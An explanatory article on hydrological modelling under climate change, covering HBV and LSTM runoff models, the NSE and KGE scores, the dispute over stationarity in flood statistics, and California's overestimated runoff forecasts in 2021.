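# Trusting learned models when conditions change: evidence from the hydrology debate over nonstationarity

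## River models and the assumption that the past represents the future

A rainfall–runoff model is a computer program that estimates a river's flow from the weather over the land that drains into it. Forecasters use these models to warn of floods a few days ahead, and water managers and hydropower companies use them to plan reservoir storage over the coming months. Engineers use them to size dam spillways, and climate researchers use them to turn projections of temperature and rain into projections of flow.

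Nearly all of these models need to be fitted to past measurements, and the fit is useful only if the future resembles the past in some relevant way. Water engineers took that resemblance for granted for most of their field's history. *Stationarity is dead* (Milly, Betancourt and colleagues, 2008) argued that, because of climate change, planners should stop assuming it by default. About ten years later, neural networks began to match the established river models, and then to beat them. Hydrologists therefore have to decide how far to trust a new kind of model while the conditions behind the old records are changing.

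The basic unit in this work is the catchment, the area of land that drains to one point on a river (also called a basin or watershed). Barring leakage underground, its water obeys a simple account, the water balance:

P = E + Q + ΔS

In the water balance P = E + Q + ΔS, P is precipitation, E is evaporation (including transpiration by plants), Q is runoff in the river, and ΔS is the change in water stored as snow, soil moisture, groundwater and lakes. Hydrologists give all four as a depth in millimetres spread over the catchment. Suppose a late-autumn storm drops 60 mm on a mountain catchment whose upper half is below freezing. A week later, 5 mm has evaporated and 20 mm has left by the river. The other 35 mm is still in the catchment, 30 mm as snow and 5 mm in the ground. The snow may not reach the river until April, so any model of this river has to keep track of the stored water through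 the winter.

### The storm in a process-based model

Process-based models represent a catchment with explicit stores and flows of water. The simpler ones, known as conceptual models, use only a few connected stores. A typical example is HBV, which Sten Bergström began developing at the Swedish Meteorological and Hydrological Institute in the early 1970s. *A retrospective on hydrological catchment modelling based on half a century* (Seibert and Bergström, 2022) describes how HBV works and what people have done with it since.

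The storm reaches the snow store first. HBV divides a mountain catchment into elevation zones, lowers the temperature with height, and counts precipitation as snow wherever the air is colder than a threshold near 0 °C. The upper half of the catchment is colder than that, so its 30 mm goes into the snow store. HBV calculates melt with a rule of thumb that each degree above the threshold melts a fixed depth of snow per day. If that depth is 3 mm, a spring day five degrees above the threshold melts 15 mm. The snowpack holds some of the meltwater before releasing it.

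Rain on the lower half goes to the soil store, whose maximum capacity is called FC. The share of each incoming millimetre that passes through to the groundwater equals the fraction of the store that is already full (current soil moisture divided by FC), raised to a power called BETA. With BETA at 2, a half-full soil passes on a quarter of the water and a soil at 90% of capacity passes on 81%. A storm that barely raises the river after a dry summer can therefore flood the valley after a wet one. Evaporation empties the soil store. It runs at the potential rate (potential evapotranspiration, or PET, the amount that would evaporate and transpire if water were unlimited) while the soil is wet, and slows as the soil dries.

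The last two stores hold groundwater. The upper one releases faster flow through two outlets and also leaks into the lower one, which feeds the river slowly for months through a single outlet. A function then smooths the total outflow over several days. Water that leaves one store either enters another or leaves the catchment, so the water balance holds for any values of FC, BETA and the other parameters.

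Those values are the weak point, because modellers can't measure them directly and have to find them by fitting. FC shares its initials with the "field capacity" that soil scientists measure in samples, but it is a different quantity, and BETA can't be measured in the soil either. *Hybrid models generalize better to warmer climate conditions* (Bohl, Wood and colleagues, 2026) used a version of HBV with 14 such values on rivers in central Europe.

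### The storm in a neural network

A learned model starts with no stores at all. The standard one for rivers is the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which Kratzert, Klotz and colleagues (2018), in *Rainfall–runoff modelling using Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM) networks*, applied to 241 American catchments. To estimate one day's flow, their network took in 365 days of weather: precipitation, minimum and maximum temperature, solar radiation and vapour pressure. It processed the days in order and carried forward a list of numbers called the cell state, updating each number every day:

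c(t) = f(t) × c(t−1) + i(t) × c̃(t)

Here c(t−1) is yesterday's value and c̃(t) is a candidate for new content, between −1 and 1. The network computes this candidate from today's weather and its previous output. The forget gate f(t) and the input gate i(t) both lie between 0 and 1. When f is near 1 and i is near 0, the old value can stay almost unchanged for months. A third gate controls how much of the cell state passes into the layer's output. After the last day, a weighted sum of those outputs gives the flow.

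On the day of a snowstorm, the LSTM receives a high precipitation value and a low temperature, but nothing that labels the combination as snow. To predict April's flow correctly, it must have learned weights that raise some part of its cell state on cold wet days, hold it there over the winter, and lower it during the thaw. Kratzert and colleagues found a number in one trained network's cell state that behaved almost exactly this way. It rose once temperatures fell below freezing and dropped quickly when the nightly minimum rose above zero, although the training data contained no measurements of snow. They called the analysis preliminary, and it covers one number in one catchment over one year. A second experiment also supports this interpretation. An older type of recurrent network, which retains little information for more than about ten days, predicted too much flow in winter and too little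 during the melt in a snowy catchment where the LSTM had little trouble.

However, the cell state is not in millimetres, and no equation in the network forces the water coming out to match the water going in. This small LSTM has two layers of 20 cell-state numbers each and 5,381 fitted values in total.

HBV and the LSTM both depend on data, but to different degrees. HBV's designers fixed its structure in advance and left a handful of parameters to be fitted, whereas an LSTM learns almost the whole relation between weather and flow from data. Hybrid models, which join a network to explicit stores or physical constraints, lie in between. Seibert and Bergström recall that some Swedish academics once classed HBV as curve fitting because it needed calibration. They answered that HBV obeys the water balance, which is a physical law, and that a more detailed model is not automatically a truer one.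 The two kinds of model also usually use different amounts of data. Modellers typically fit HBV to one river at a time, while Kratzert (2019) trained a single LSTM on 531 catchments, giving it fixed attributes of each catchment alongside the weather.

### Fitting a model and scoring it

Calibration, which is called training in machine learning, means adjusting a model's parameters until its output matches observations. In the 1970s, one run of the HBV model took about half a day, and a hydrologist would make 10 to 30 runs by hand, comparing plots of simulated and observed flow. Bohl and colleagues used an algorithm to make 1,000 attempts per catchment. The search is more efficient with neural networks because calculus gives the direction to change each weight to reduce the error. Kratzert and colleagues adjusted the weights using batches of 512 randomly chosen days, and went through the whole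 record 50 times when they trained a network on one river.

A close match to the data used for fitting proves little, because a model with enough parameters can fit the noise in a record as well as its regularities. Modellers therefore usually fit a model on one part of the record and test it on a held-out part, which hydrologists call a split-sample test. Kratzert and colleagues fitted on 15 years of data and tested on the years that followed. Both their LSTM and the model they compared it with, the process-based Sacramento model used in American river forecasting, scored lower on the test years than on the fitting years.

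The score in most such tests is the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, or NSE:

NSE = 1 − Σ(simulated − observed)² / Σ(observed − mean observed)²

A perfect simulation scores 1. A model that does no better than quoting the river's average flow every day scores 0, and there is no lower limit. Take five days of invented flows, in millimetres per day, and two models:

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 | Mean |
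|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 2 | 4 | 10 | 6 | 3 | 5.0 |
| Model A | 3 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 5.0 |
| Model B | 3 | 5 | 12 | 6 | 3 | 5.8 |

The observed flows differ from their mean by −3, −1, 5, 1 and −2, and the squares of these add up to 40. Model A's errors are 1, 0, −2, 0 and 1, with squares adding up to 6, so its NSE is 1 − 6/40 = 0.85. Model B's errors are 1, 1, 2, 0 and 0, with squares also adding up to 6, so its NSE is also 0.85. But a dam engineer would not consider the models equally good, because Model A has the right total volume and a flood peak 20% too low, while Model B has a peak 20% too high and 16% too much water overall.

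Gupta, Kling and colleagues (2009), in *Decomposition of the mean squared error and NSE performance criteria*, worked out why this happens. NSE mixes three separate qualities in one number, and they proposed another score that keeps them apart, now known as the Kling–Gupta efficiency, or KGE:

KGE = 1 − √[(r − 1)² + (α − 1)² + (β − 1)²]

The correlation r reflects timing and shape, α is the standard deviation of the simulated flows divided by that of the observed flows, and β is the simulated mean divided by the observed mean. All three are 1 for a perfect model. Model A has r = 0.99, α = 0.63 and β = 1, which gives a KGE of 0.63. Model B has r = 0.98, α = 1.17 and β = 1.16, which gives a KGE of 0.77. Gupta and colleagues also proved that, other things equal, NSE is highest when α equals r. Since r is always below 1 in practice, calibrating on NSE favours models whose flows vary too little,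 as Model A's do, and which therefore underestimate floods.

The choice of score can change how the two families compare. For 1960–1990, the LSTM of Bohl and colleagues reached a median NSE of 0.79 on catchments whose flow records they had kept out of its training. HBV reached 0.66, even when they calibrated it on each catchment's own record from those years. On KGE, however, the two models are nearly the same, with 0.76 for the LSTM and 0.75 for HBV.

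Both scores can also be high on strongly seasonal rivers when a model simulates the differences between years poorly, which matters a good deal in a changing climate. Ruzzante, Knoben and colleagues (2026), in *High Nash–Sutcliffe Efficiencies conceal poor simulations of interannual variance in seasonal regimes*, tested a "model" that only repeats the average flow for each calendar day, taken from other years. Its median NSE across 20,338 gauges was only 0.11, but it scored above 0.5 at a tenth of them and above 0.8 on some snowy and tropical rivers. These averages cannot represent any change from one year to the next, so a high NSE on such a river is not evidence that a model can simulate those changes. Of the 18 real models they also tested, six of which were LSTMs, nearly all had higher overall scores on strongly seasonal rivers but simulated the differences between years less well there.

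### Equal scores, different models

Models A and B are a small example of equifinality, the hydrologists' term for different models, or different parameter values in one model, earning the same score. Bergström found it in the 1970s when he mapped HBV's error around its best parameter values. Where the map showed no distinct peak, parameters were compensating for one another or had little effect. Equifinality also occurs between model designs. Seibert and Bergström cite a 1986 World Meteorological Organization comparison of snowmelt models that could not rank the models and found no link between their complexity and the quality of their results. A similar problem occurs in learned models, because training from different random starting weights produces different networks. Bohl and colleagues trained five networks for each group of catchments and averaged them.

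A river model can match past flows because its errors cancel out. This may be harmless when forecasting next week's flow, but it becomes a problem when conditions change. Suppose a catchment receives 1,000 mm of precipitation a year, of which 400 mm evaporates and 600 mm flows down the river, but its gauges miss some of the snow and record only 900 mm. A model calibrated on those gauges can still match the 600 mm of runoff by setting evaporation at 300 mm. If warming then raises evaporation by a fifth and precipitation stays the same, true runoff falls by 80 mm, but the model's runoff falls by only 60 mm. The projection misses a quarter of the loss, and comparing the model with past flows would not have revealed the error. The best-known statement of this concern is from the hydrologist James Kirchner, who in 2006 called for models that get the right answers for the right reasons.

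### What has to stay the same

Milly and colleagues define a variable, such as the yearly flood peak, as stationary if its probability distribution does not change over time, or changes only with the seasons and repeats every year, and if one can estimate the distribution's properties from the measured record. A stationary river still has droughts and floods, but their probabilities stay fixed, so a flood with a 1% chance of being exceeded this year has the same 1% chance in fifty years. Under nonstationarity, these probabilities change.

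An engineer who estimates the 1% flood from a list of past peaks assumes directly that the past represents the future. A runoff model needs a weaker assumption, because weather is an input and the user can supply warmer or wetter weather than the past had. The probabilities of flow can therefore change, but the relation between weather and flow must stay as it was in the calibration years unless the model represents whatever alters it.

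In HBV, this requirement applies mainly to the fitted parameters. If forest replaces pasture, the old values of FC and BETA may no longer suit the catchment. The evaporation input also depends on the past, though less visibly. Users commonly supply twelve long-term monthly averages of potential evaporation (PET), so unless they correct for temperature, a hot July has the same PET as a cool one, and a warmer century the same as the last. The way people use the model can also introduce the full assumption that the past represents the future. For seasonal forecasts, Swedish hydrologists started HBV from the current state of the snow and soil and ran it with the weather of many past years, which treats those years as a fair sample of the coming season. For dam safety, they combined heavy rain, extreme snowmelt and wet ground, each taken from observations, and simulated floods often more than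 twice as large as any on record. These simulations apply the fitted relation far outside the range of the data used to fit it. Sweden added a strategy for climate change to its guidelines for these design floods in 2015 and again in 2021.

An LSTM learns the whole relation between weather and streamflow from past data, so more of the model depends on the past representing the future. Even the scaling of its inputs comes from the past. Kratzert and colleagues subtracted the calibration-period mean from each weather variable and divided by the standard deviation for that period, so a day hotter than any in those years gives the network a temperature input above its training range. The network may still respond sensibly, but if it doesn't, no water balance limits the error. The attributes that describe a catchment's climate and land cover also stay fixed until someone updates them, even if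 the catchment changes.

Ordinary held-out testing is poorly suited to finding these problems in either family of models when the test years and fitting years have similar climates. Bohl and colleagues therefore fitted their models to data from 1960–1990 and scored them again on data from 2000–2023, when the typical catchment was 1.4 °C warmer.

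## Deciding whether the past record can still be used: the dispute over stationarity

Engineers commonly size a levee or bridge for the flood that the river has a 1% chance of exceeding in any one year. The structure may stand for decades, so its owner cares about the risk over its whole life. If that yearly chance stays fixed and each year is independent of the last, the chance of at least one exceedance in 30 years is

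1 − 0.99³⁰ = 0.26

Now suppose the yearly chance rises steadily from 1% to 2% over those 30 years. The yearly chances of staying below the design level then fall from 0.99 to 0.98, and multiplying all thirty gives 0.64, so the risk is about 36%. That is two-fifths more than the design allowed for, but the owner is unlikely to notice from experience, because the expected number of exceedances has risen only from 0.30 to 0.45. Hydrologists have argued since 2008 about whether engineers should stop treating the yearly chance as fixed.

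### The case for giving up the assumption

Milly and colleagues wrote their 2008 article for the planners behind more than $500 billion a year of spending on water infrastructure, and declared stationarity dead as the default assumption in planning. They accepted that dams, drainage and changing land use had long altered river flows. But engineers had tools to correct for known disturbances within a river basin, and they generally treated natural swings in climate as small enough to ignore. Milly and colleagues argued that greenhouse warming was different because it changes the averages and extremes of precipitation, evaporation and river flow across the world, and will go on doing so for decades even if emissions fall sharply.

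Milly and colleagues based part of their case on physical reasoning. Warmer air carries more water vapour, which increases precipitation where the vapour converges, while the dry subtropical belt expands towards the poles and shrinking snowpacks store less water between seasons. They also printed a map of how runoff would change between 1900–1970 and the middle of this century, using the median projection of 12 climate models, with changes of up to about 40% in either direction. The map coloured a region only if at least eight models agreed on whether runoff would rise or fall. This threshold is lenient, since 12 coin tosses give at least eight heads or at least eight tails 39% of the time. The models could also reproduce the global pattern of observed trends in yearly streamflow, which is stronger evidence for them because natural variability alone was unlikely to produce that pattern. The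 evidence for floods was weaker, and Milly and colleagues acknowledged that attempts to detect a change in global flood frequency had been equivocal.

The article proposed nonstationary probability models to replace the assumption of stationarity. Hydrologists would estimate how the distribution of a variable such as the yearly flood peak changes over time, using measured records, traces of older floods and droughts, and projections from several climate models under several emissions scenarios. Planners would then use the estimates to weigh the costs and risks of, say, a larger reservoir. The article did not supply a method for doing this.

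### A property of models, not of rivers

The most fundamental objection is that only a model of a river, not the river itself, can be stationary or nonstationary. Koutsoyiannis and Montanari (2015), in *Negligent killing of scientific concepts*, trace the term to the mathematicians Khinchin and Kolmogorov, who defined it in the 1930s for stochastic processes. A stochastic process is a family of random variables, one for each moment, and it is stationary if shifting all the times by the same amount leaves the variables' joint probabilities unchanged. A river has only one history, which changes constantly, and the probabilities belong to the model a hydrologist chooses to describe that history.

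Their argument has practical consequences, which a simple equation makes clear:

x(t) = d(t) + v(t)

Here x is the variable of interest, such as yearly flow, and v is a stationary random part. If d is a known function of time, x is nonstationary, but if d varies randomly with fixed statistics, x is stationary however much it changes. Koutsoyiannis and Montanari therefore allow a nonstationary model only when the modeller can derive d(t) by reasoning and then confirm it on data not used to build the model. A planned reservoir or a measured spread of paved land can meet that standard, but a curve fitted to past floods can't. Using such a curve is also dangerous, because counting part of the past variation as a trend leaves a narrower random spread around it, and the engineer will underestimate the risk if the trend is spurious.

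Matalas (2012), in *Comment on the Announced Death of Stationarity*, defended stationarity on more practical grounds. Even a series with a real trend fluctuates randomly around it, and the usual statistics still apply to those fluctuations. No trend can continue forever, and one can never be sure that an apparent trend is real. Matalas added that reservoirs and supply networks have enough slack to cope with considerable stress, at least for a while, so the assumption of stationarity was still useful to planners.

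The point about definitions is correct, but an engineer building a levee still has to choose a flood probability for the 2050s, whatever the model is called. The demand for a mechanism is more important, and much of the later argument is about whether climate physics provides one.

### Persistence that looks like a trend

Wet years tend to cluster, and so do dry years. In some series the clustering extends to decades and longer, so that even 30-year averages drift up and down without any outside cause. Hydrologists call this long-term persistence, or the Hurst phenomenon, and measure it with a parameter H, which is 0.5 for independent years and approaches 1 as persistence grows. In the standard model of persistence, the average of n years is as precise as the average of n^(2−2H) independent years. With H at 0.8, a century of measurements estimates the long-term mean about as precisely as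 six independent years would.

A short stretch of such a series can easily look as if conditions have changed. Koutsoyiannis and Montanari generated 1,000 values from a stationary process and treated the first 150 as the observed past. Those 150 show a large upward jump at step 70 and a smaller drop at step 120. An analyst following common practice would fit three regimes, although one unchanging process produced all 150 values, and the fit would be useless for predicting the other 850. For such a series, Koutsoyiannis and Montanari recommend forecasting the near future with the recent average and a reduced variance, and the distant future with the long-term average and the full variance.

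Serinaldi, Kilsby and Lombardo (2018), in *Untenable nonstationarity*, tested whether statistics could tell persistence from a real change. They used two artificial series, presented as yearly flows from 1916 to 2015 for two rivers, the Nera and the Velino. The Nera was independent random noise with a step added, while the Velino came from a stationary process with H at 0.8 and contained no imposed change. Both appeared to shift around 1974–1975. The Pettitt test, which looks for a single jump, found a significant change in each, and so did four versions of it designed to allow for correlation between years. Serinaldi and colleagues took the Velino's 100 values from a longer series of 2,000 and noted that a quick look is enough to find similar stretches. The example therefore shows that the tests can find a significant change where none was imposed, but not how often this happens.

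The evidence from real rivers is not clear either. Villarini and colleagues examined yearly peaks from 50 American rivers and concluded that it was easier to proclaim the death of stationarity than to prove it from such data, as the blogger jfleck (2009) reported in *If Stationarity Dies, How Will We Know?* In *A perspective on nonstationarity and water management*, Hirsch (2011), a co-author of the 2008 article, reported very mixed trends in American annual floods, with strong clusters of increases and one of decreases. Serinaldi and colleagues later analysed 250 American flow records little affected by dams or withdrawals, and found that estimating the correlation between years from daily flows could dramatically change the results of trend tests.

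### How much fifty years of peaks can reveal

Suppose, then, that a trend is real and years are independent. It is still hard to measure. A common description of yearly flood peaks is the Gumbel distribution, and its simplest nonstationary version lets the location parameter μ, which shifts the whole distribution up or down, change in a straight line:

P(peak > x in year t) = 1 − exp(−exp(−(x − μ(t))/σ)), with μ(t) = μ₀ + μ₁t

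The scale σ sets the spread and stays constant. An invented river with σ = 100 m³/s and a present-day μ of 300 m³/s has a 1% flood of 760 m³/s. For the yearly chance of exceeding 760 m³/s to double within 30 years, as in the levee example, μ has to rise by 70 m³/s, or about 2.3 m³/s a year.

Suppose a hydrologist fits the slope μ₁ to 50 years of peaks by maximum likelihood, the usual method, which picks the parameter values that make the observed data most probable. The standard error of the slope is about σ divided by the square root of Σ(t − t̄)², where t̄ is the middle of the record. For 50 consecutive years that square root is 102, so the standard error is just under 1 m³/s a year. If the estimate happens to be 2.3, its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.4 to 4.2.

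| Slope (m³/s per year) | Yearly chance of exceeding 760 m³/s after 30 years | Chance of at least one exceedance in 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (stationary) | 1.0% | 26% |
| 0.4 (lower limit) | 1.1% | 27% |
| 2.3 (estimate) | 2.0% | 35% |
| 4.2 (upper limit) | 3.5% | 45% |

The middle estimate is 35%, slightly below the earlier 36%, because in this model the yearly chance grows slowly at first and faster later. The limits range from almost no change in the yearly chance to more than a tripling. This range is too narrow because the calculation assumes that the Gumbel shape is right, that today's 1% flood is known exactly, and that the trend will continue in a straight line for another 30 years. Accounting for persistence would widen the range further.

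Montanari and Koutsoyiannis (2014), in *Modeling and Mitigating Natural Hazards*, treat the decision as ordinary model selection. Adding a real trend removes bias from the estimate, but the extra parameter increases its variance, and the better model is the one with the smaller combined error. On the invented river, the standard error of the 1% flood 30 years from now is 57 m³/s for the stationary model and 78 m³/s for the trend model. However, the stationary estimate effectively describes the middle of the record, more than 54 years before the target date. If the true slope is 2.3, it will be about 125 m³/s too low. Combining bias and variance gives the stationary model a typical error of about 137 m³/s, compared with 78 m³/s for the trend model, so the trend model is clearly better here.

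The two models give equally accurate design floods when the true slope equals the standard error of its estimate, about 1 m³/s a year. If the slope is smaller, the model without a trend is more accurate, even though the trend is real. A standard significance test on 50 years of peaks would detect a slope of 1 only about one time in six, and would miss even the slope of 2.3 about a third of the time. So an engineer often cannot tell from the peaks alone which model to use.

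The invented river also has the advantage that its trend really is a straight line. Serinaldi and Kilsby (2015), in *Stationarity is undead*, reworked three published American examples, Little Sugar Creek in North Carolina, the Red River of the North, and Assunpink Creek in New Jersey, and added the confidence intervals. They found that when analysts choose the form of a trend by how well it fits, the choice adds uncertainty, and the resulting models may be no more accurate or credible than stationary ones. A badly chosen form can also give physically inconsistent results. They advise keeping a stationary model and widening its uncertainty to allow for persistence, unless a well-defined mechanism drives the change and will last for the structure's whole design life. Lins and Cohn (2011), in *Stationarity: Wanted dead or alive?*, had similarly argued that a simple model with well-understood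 flaws may be preferable to a sophisticated one whose link to reality is uncertain.

### The reply of 2015

Milly, Betancourt and colleagues (2015) replied to the critics in *On Critiques of "Stationarity is Dead"*, and conceded more than the title of their original article might have suggested. Their simple example of a process that can be nonstationary was Z = a + bz, where a and b are deterministic functions of time and z is random and stationary. This is practically the critics' equation. They agreed that every useful model keeps a stationary random part, and said they had declared stationarity dead only for "bottom-line" quantities such as yearly streamflow. They also agreed that extra parameters increase the variance of estimates, that records alone can rarely overturn the assumption of stationarity once long-term persistence is allowed for, and that long, continuous measurements are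 essential. They regarded climate projections as samples of possible futures, with errors that planners have to take into account, rather than as credible predictions of the distant future.

Milly and colleagues held firm on what to conclude from an inconclusive test. Analysts who use a trend test assume there is no trend unless they find strong evidence of one, which protects against false alarms. The opposite mistake, missing a trend that exists, is called a type II error. Milly and colleagues argued that planners should worry about type II errors too, because thermodynamics already gives good reason to expect the water cycle to change, and the effect is growing over the decades for which engineers build. The example of the invented river supports their argument, since a trend that doubles the flood risk in 30 years can go undetected in 50 years of peaks.

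Koutsoyiannis and Montanari had recommended assuming stationarity with "larger uncertainty" where credible predictions are lacking, and Lins and Cohn had suggested allowing for the uncertainty that human influence on the climate adds. Milly and colleagues replied to these critics that a future distribution wider than the past one is by definition nonstationary. This reply works well against Lins and Cohn, whose extra uncertainty comes from a new influence. It is less convincing against Koutsoyiannis and Montanari, who can say that the wider distribution always applied and that hydrologists had underestimated its width by ignoring persistence.

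The two sides still disagreed about how to use physical knowledge that is sound in general but vague about any particular river. Warming will change the water cycle, but neither theory nor models can give d(t) for a single catchment with much confidence. To the critics, this means there is no usable function. Montanari and Koutsoyiannis warn that unreliable projections can increase bias as well as variance. Milly and colleagues argue that leaving the change out treats it as zero, which is also a guess and probably a worse one. They wanted to combine theory, climate models, flow data and expert opinion, but admitted that no one had yet found a suitable successor to stationarity.

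### What design standards assumed in 2025 and 2026

Most official estimates still rest on the assumption of stationarity. For American rivers, the federal guidelines, Bulletin 17C, tell analysts to fit one fixed distribution, the log-Pearson Type III, to the yearly peaks, and to use time-varying parameters only where they can justify them. In Britain, the government report *Rapid evidence assessment of non-stationarity in sources of UK flooding* describes stationarity as the basis for estimating extreme rainfall, river flows, waves and storm surges. British practice routinely drops the assumption only for mean sea level. Dam designers use the probable maximum precipitation, which is roughly the most rain that could physically fall on a place. Traditional estimates of it also assume a stationary climate, according to the Canadian Water Resources Association's *Probable Maximum Precipitation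 and Flood Estimation Under Climate Change* (2026). American law now requires the country's probable maximum precipitation estimates to be updated at least every ten years, and future updates must consider nonstationarity (*Title 15, §8562*, reproduced by PolicyRisk).

The largest change under way is to American rainfall statistics. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) publishes Atlas 14, which gives the depth of rain to expect at a given place for each storm duration and yearly probability. Many drainage standards and floodplain regulations refer to it. Atlas 14 assumes stationarity, and its estimates for Ohio, Illinois and Tennessee date from 2004. Its replacement, Atlas 15, will use nonstationary statistics. In its *Hydrometeorological Design Studies Center Progress Report* (May 2026), NOAA expected preliminary estimates for the lower 48 states in September 2026.

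NOAA's plans for including future estimates in Atlas 15 have been less certain. NOAA originally planned one volume of present-day estimates, based on past measurements and their trends, and a second that would multiply those estimates by changes taken from climate models. In July 2025, the Daily Herald's *NOAA was developing tool to help communities prepare for extreme rainfall* reported that a review ordered by the Commerce Secretary that spring had put the second volume on hold. By August, NOAA had confirmed that both volumes were going ahead, according to the Association of State Floodplain Managers' *After Brief Delay, NOAA's Atlas 15 Project Moves Ahead*. Yet a NOAA presentation by Smith (2025) described the full release as a single volume of present-day estimates.

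A single present-day volume would be something of a compromise between the two camps. NOAA would use a trend to update the old measurements, and engineers would then use the result as a fixed value for culverts and drains that may last 50 years or more. Koutsoyiannis and Montanari recommend a similar step, which they call "stationarizing" the past, though for changes with a known cause, such as a new dam. However, the estimates would start to go out of date as soon as NOAA published them. Jeremy Porter of First Street Foundation, a nonprofit that studies climate risk, told reporters that they would be outdated very quickly.

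Nonstationary statistics also do not correct errors in the data, which can matter as much as the choice of model when an estimate depends on a few extreme values. While preparing new Atlas 14 estimates for the eastern states, NOAA staff found that the archive listed 1.10 inches of rain at Murfreesboro, North Carolina, during Hurricane Floyd in 1999, when the measured amount was 11.10 inches.

### A simple wrong model or a flexible uncertain one

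An engineer with only a list of past flood peaks can use a stationary model or one with a trend, and neither is satisfactory. The stationary model is almost certainly wrong about the future, but its error is easy to understand, and a wider safety margin can cover part of it. The model with a trend could be right, but 50 years of data leave its slope so uncertain that it may justify either doing nothing or building much higher. The engineer therefore has to consider the cost of each mistake. Making a levee slightly higher during construction may be an inexpensive precaution against a trend that no test can yet confirm, whereas enlarging a major dam for a spurious trend could waste a great deal of money.

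More evidence has to come from outside the list of peaks. If a catchment is warming and its floods come from melting snow, a runoff model can calculate how less snow changes the flood without estimating a trend from the peaks. This is the kind of mechanism the critics ask for, but the model also has to meet their other condition by predicting data not used to build it. Forecast failures in California and Australia have shown that a model can fit the past well and still fail this test.

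## Working out what has changed: failures in California and Australia

When a runoff model fails in new conditions, its user needs to know what changed before trying to repair it. The weather may have moved outside the range the model was fitted to, or the catchment may have begun to produce a different flow from the same weather. Hydrologists had to work this out in California in 2021, and in south-eastern Australia from 1997 onwards, after their models overestimated river flows.

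### Input shift and relation shift

In an invented catchment, yearly runoff equals the square of yearly rainfall divided by 2,500, with both in millimetres, so 1,000 mm of rain gives 400 mm of runoff. Rainfall on record ranges from 800 to 1,200 mm. A hydrologist who doesn't know the true rule fits a straight line to the record:

runoff = 0.8 × rainfall − 392

Within that range the line is never wrong by more than 8 mm, so it would also do well on held-out years from the same record. It does much worse in two other kinds of year:

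| | Rainfall (mm) | True runoff (mm) | Line's estimate (mm) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary year | 1,000 | 400 | 408 | +2% |
| Very dry year, unchanged catchment | 600 | 144 | 88 | −39% |
| Ordinary rain, changed catchment | 1,000 | 300 | 408 | +36% |

The very dry year is an input shift. Rainfall is outside the range seen in training, but the catchment still follows its old rule, so a model with the right curve would still work. The user can also anticipate the problem, because 600 mm is lower than any rainfall on record.

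The change in the catchment is a relation shift, because the same rain now yields a different flow. The user cannot detect the shift from rainfall alone, only by comparing the estimated flow with the measured flow. No formula based on rainfall alone can be right both before and after the change.

The diagnosis also depends on the model's inputs. The missing 100 mm may have soaked into ground that had dried out the year before. If so, a model that tracks soil water would need no new rule, because very dry soil is an unusual value of one of its variables. A relation shift in a small model can therefore be an input shift in a fuller one, and this matters in both real cases.

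### California's forecasts in the spring of 2021

Snow builds up in California's mountains until about the start of April, then melts into the rivers and reservoirs through spring and early summer. Each month from February to May, the state's Department of Water Resources publishes a forecast of the total runoff from April to July. Farmers use the forecast to choose crops, cities use it to plan their water supplies, and some reservoir operators must adjust how much water they release based on it.

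The California State Auditor's *Department of Water Resources* (2023) describes how the department made these forecasts. Staff entered the precipitation, snow and runoff measured so far into a statistical equation, and generally used historical medians for the months still to come. The equation then estimated runoff based on how those values had related to it in the past. Its inputs did not include temperature or soil moisture. The department published the median forecast with a range that had an 80% chance of containing the actual runoff.

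On 1 April 2021 the snowpack held about 60% of its average water for the date. According to the California Department of Water Resources' *Water Year 2021* (2021), that day's median runoff forecasts were too high by 68% for the Sacramento River region, 45% for the San Joaquin River region and 46% for the Tulare Lake region. These percentages are relative to the actual runoff, so about 40% of the water expected in the Sacramento River region did not arrive.

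The auditor's month-by-month figures combine the Sacramento and San Joaquin valleys, where the actual runoff was about 3.5 million acre-feet (an acre-foot is about 1,233 cubic metres):

| Forecast | Median (million acre-feet) | Excess over actual runoff | Actual runoff within 80% range? |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 7.0 | 100% | No |
| March | 6.0 | 71% | No |
| April | 5.7 | 63% | No |
| May | 4.0 | 14% | Yes |

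Even the lower end of April's range was 385,000 acre-feet too high. That miss alone is weak evidence against the forecasting method, because a sound 80% range should still lie entirely above the outcome about one year in ten. The misses in February, March and April count as little more than one, since all three forecasts were of the same runoff. The size of the errors and their growth over time are more worrying. The average error of the median forecasts exceeded 100% in 2021, compared with about 20% to 50% in the previous four years. The department had also noted in 2018 that its errors had grown in most basins since 1997, and had suggested climate change as a possible cause.

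### Where the water went

California's major Central Valley rivers carried about as much water in 2021 as in 2014 and 2015, when the April snowpack was only 25% and 5% of average. The 2021 snowpack was well within the range of earlier years, but it produced much less runoff than the equation predicted. For a model that relied on snow, precipitation and earlier runoff, this was a relation shift.

Dry soil was one reason. The previous year had been hot and dry, and little rain fell in the mountains before the snow came. The California-Nevada River Forecast Center's *2021 Water Year Recap* (2021) reports near-record-low soil moisture, although those records began only around 2004. During a warm spell in late March and early April, snow sensors showed rapid melting, but the rivers barely rose because the soil was absorbing much of the early meltwater at lower elevations.

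The weather after 1 April also differed from what the department had assumed. Abatzoglou, Rallings and colleagues (2021) estimated that the Sierra Nevada received about three inches less precipitation than usual that April. The snowpack shrank from about 60% of normal to 20% within the month. Warm, dry air also raised potential evaporation to near-record levels, though this was only about an inch above the April average. These errors in the assumed inputs would have made the forecast wrong even if the relation between weather and runoff had stayed the same.

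Abatzoglou and colleagues considered two other explanations. They thought it unlikely that much snow had turned directly into vapour, because this usually removes less than 10% of the snowpack on the western slope of the Sierra. They took more seriously the possibility that there had been less snow than the department believed. A large storm in January had left deep snow at lower elevations while the higher mountains remained short of it. A limited network of measuring stations could easily miss this unusual pattern, so part of the "missing" water may never have existed. They concluded that dry soils and dry air were the most likely main causes and that the lack of April rain had contributed, but they did not calculate how much of the loss each had caused.

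The state's forecasts can be compared with those of the federal California-Nevada River Forecast Center, whose model represents soil moisture and other physical processes. During April 2021, the federal centre projected April–July runoff at 30–50% of normal (California-Nevada River Forecast Center, 2021), whereas the state's early-April forecasts were mostly between 59% and 70%. The California Department of Water Resources' *Hydroclimate Report Water Year 2021* gives final figures of 35% for the Sacramento system and 33% for the San Joaquin. The comparison somewhat favours the federal centre because its projections came after more of April's dry weather, but its forecasts had already been much lower than the state's in March.

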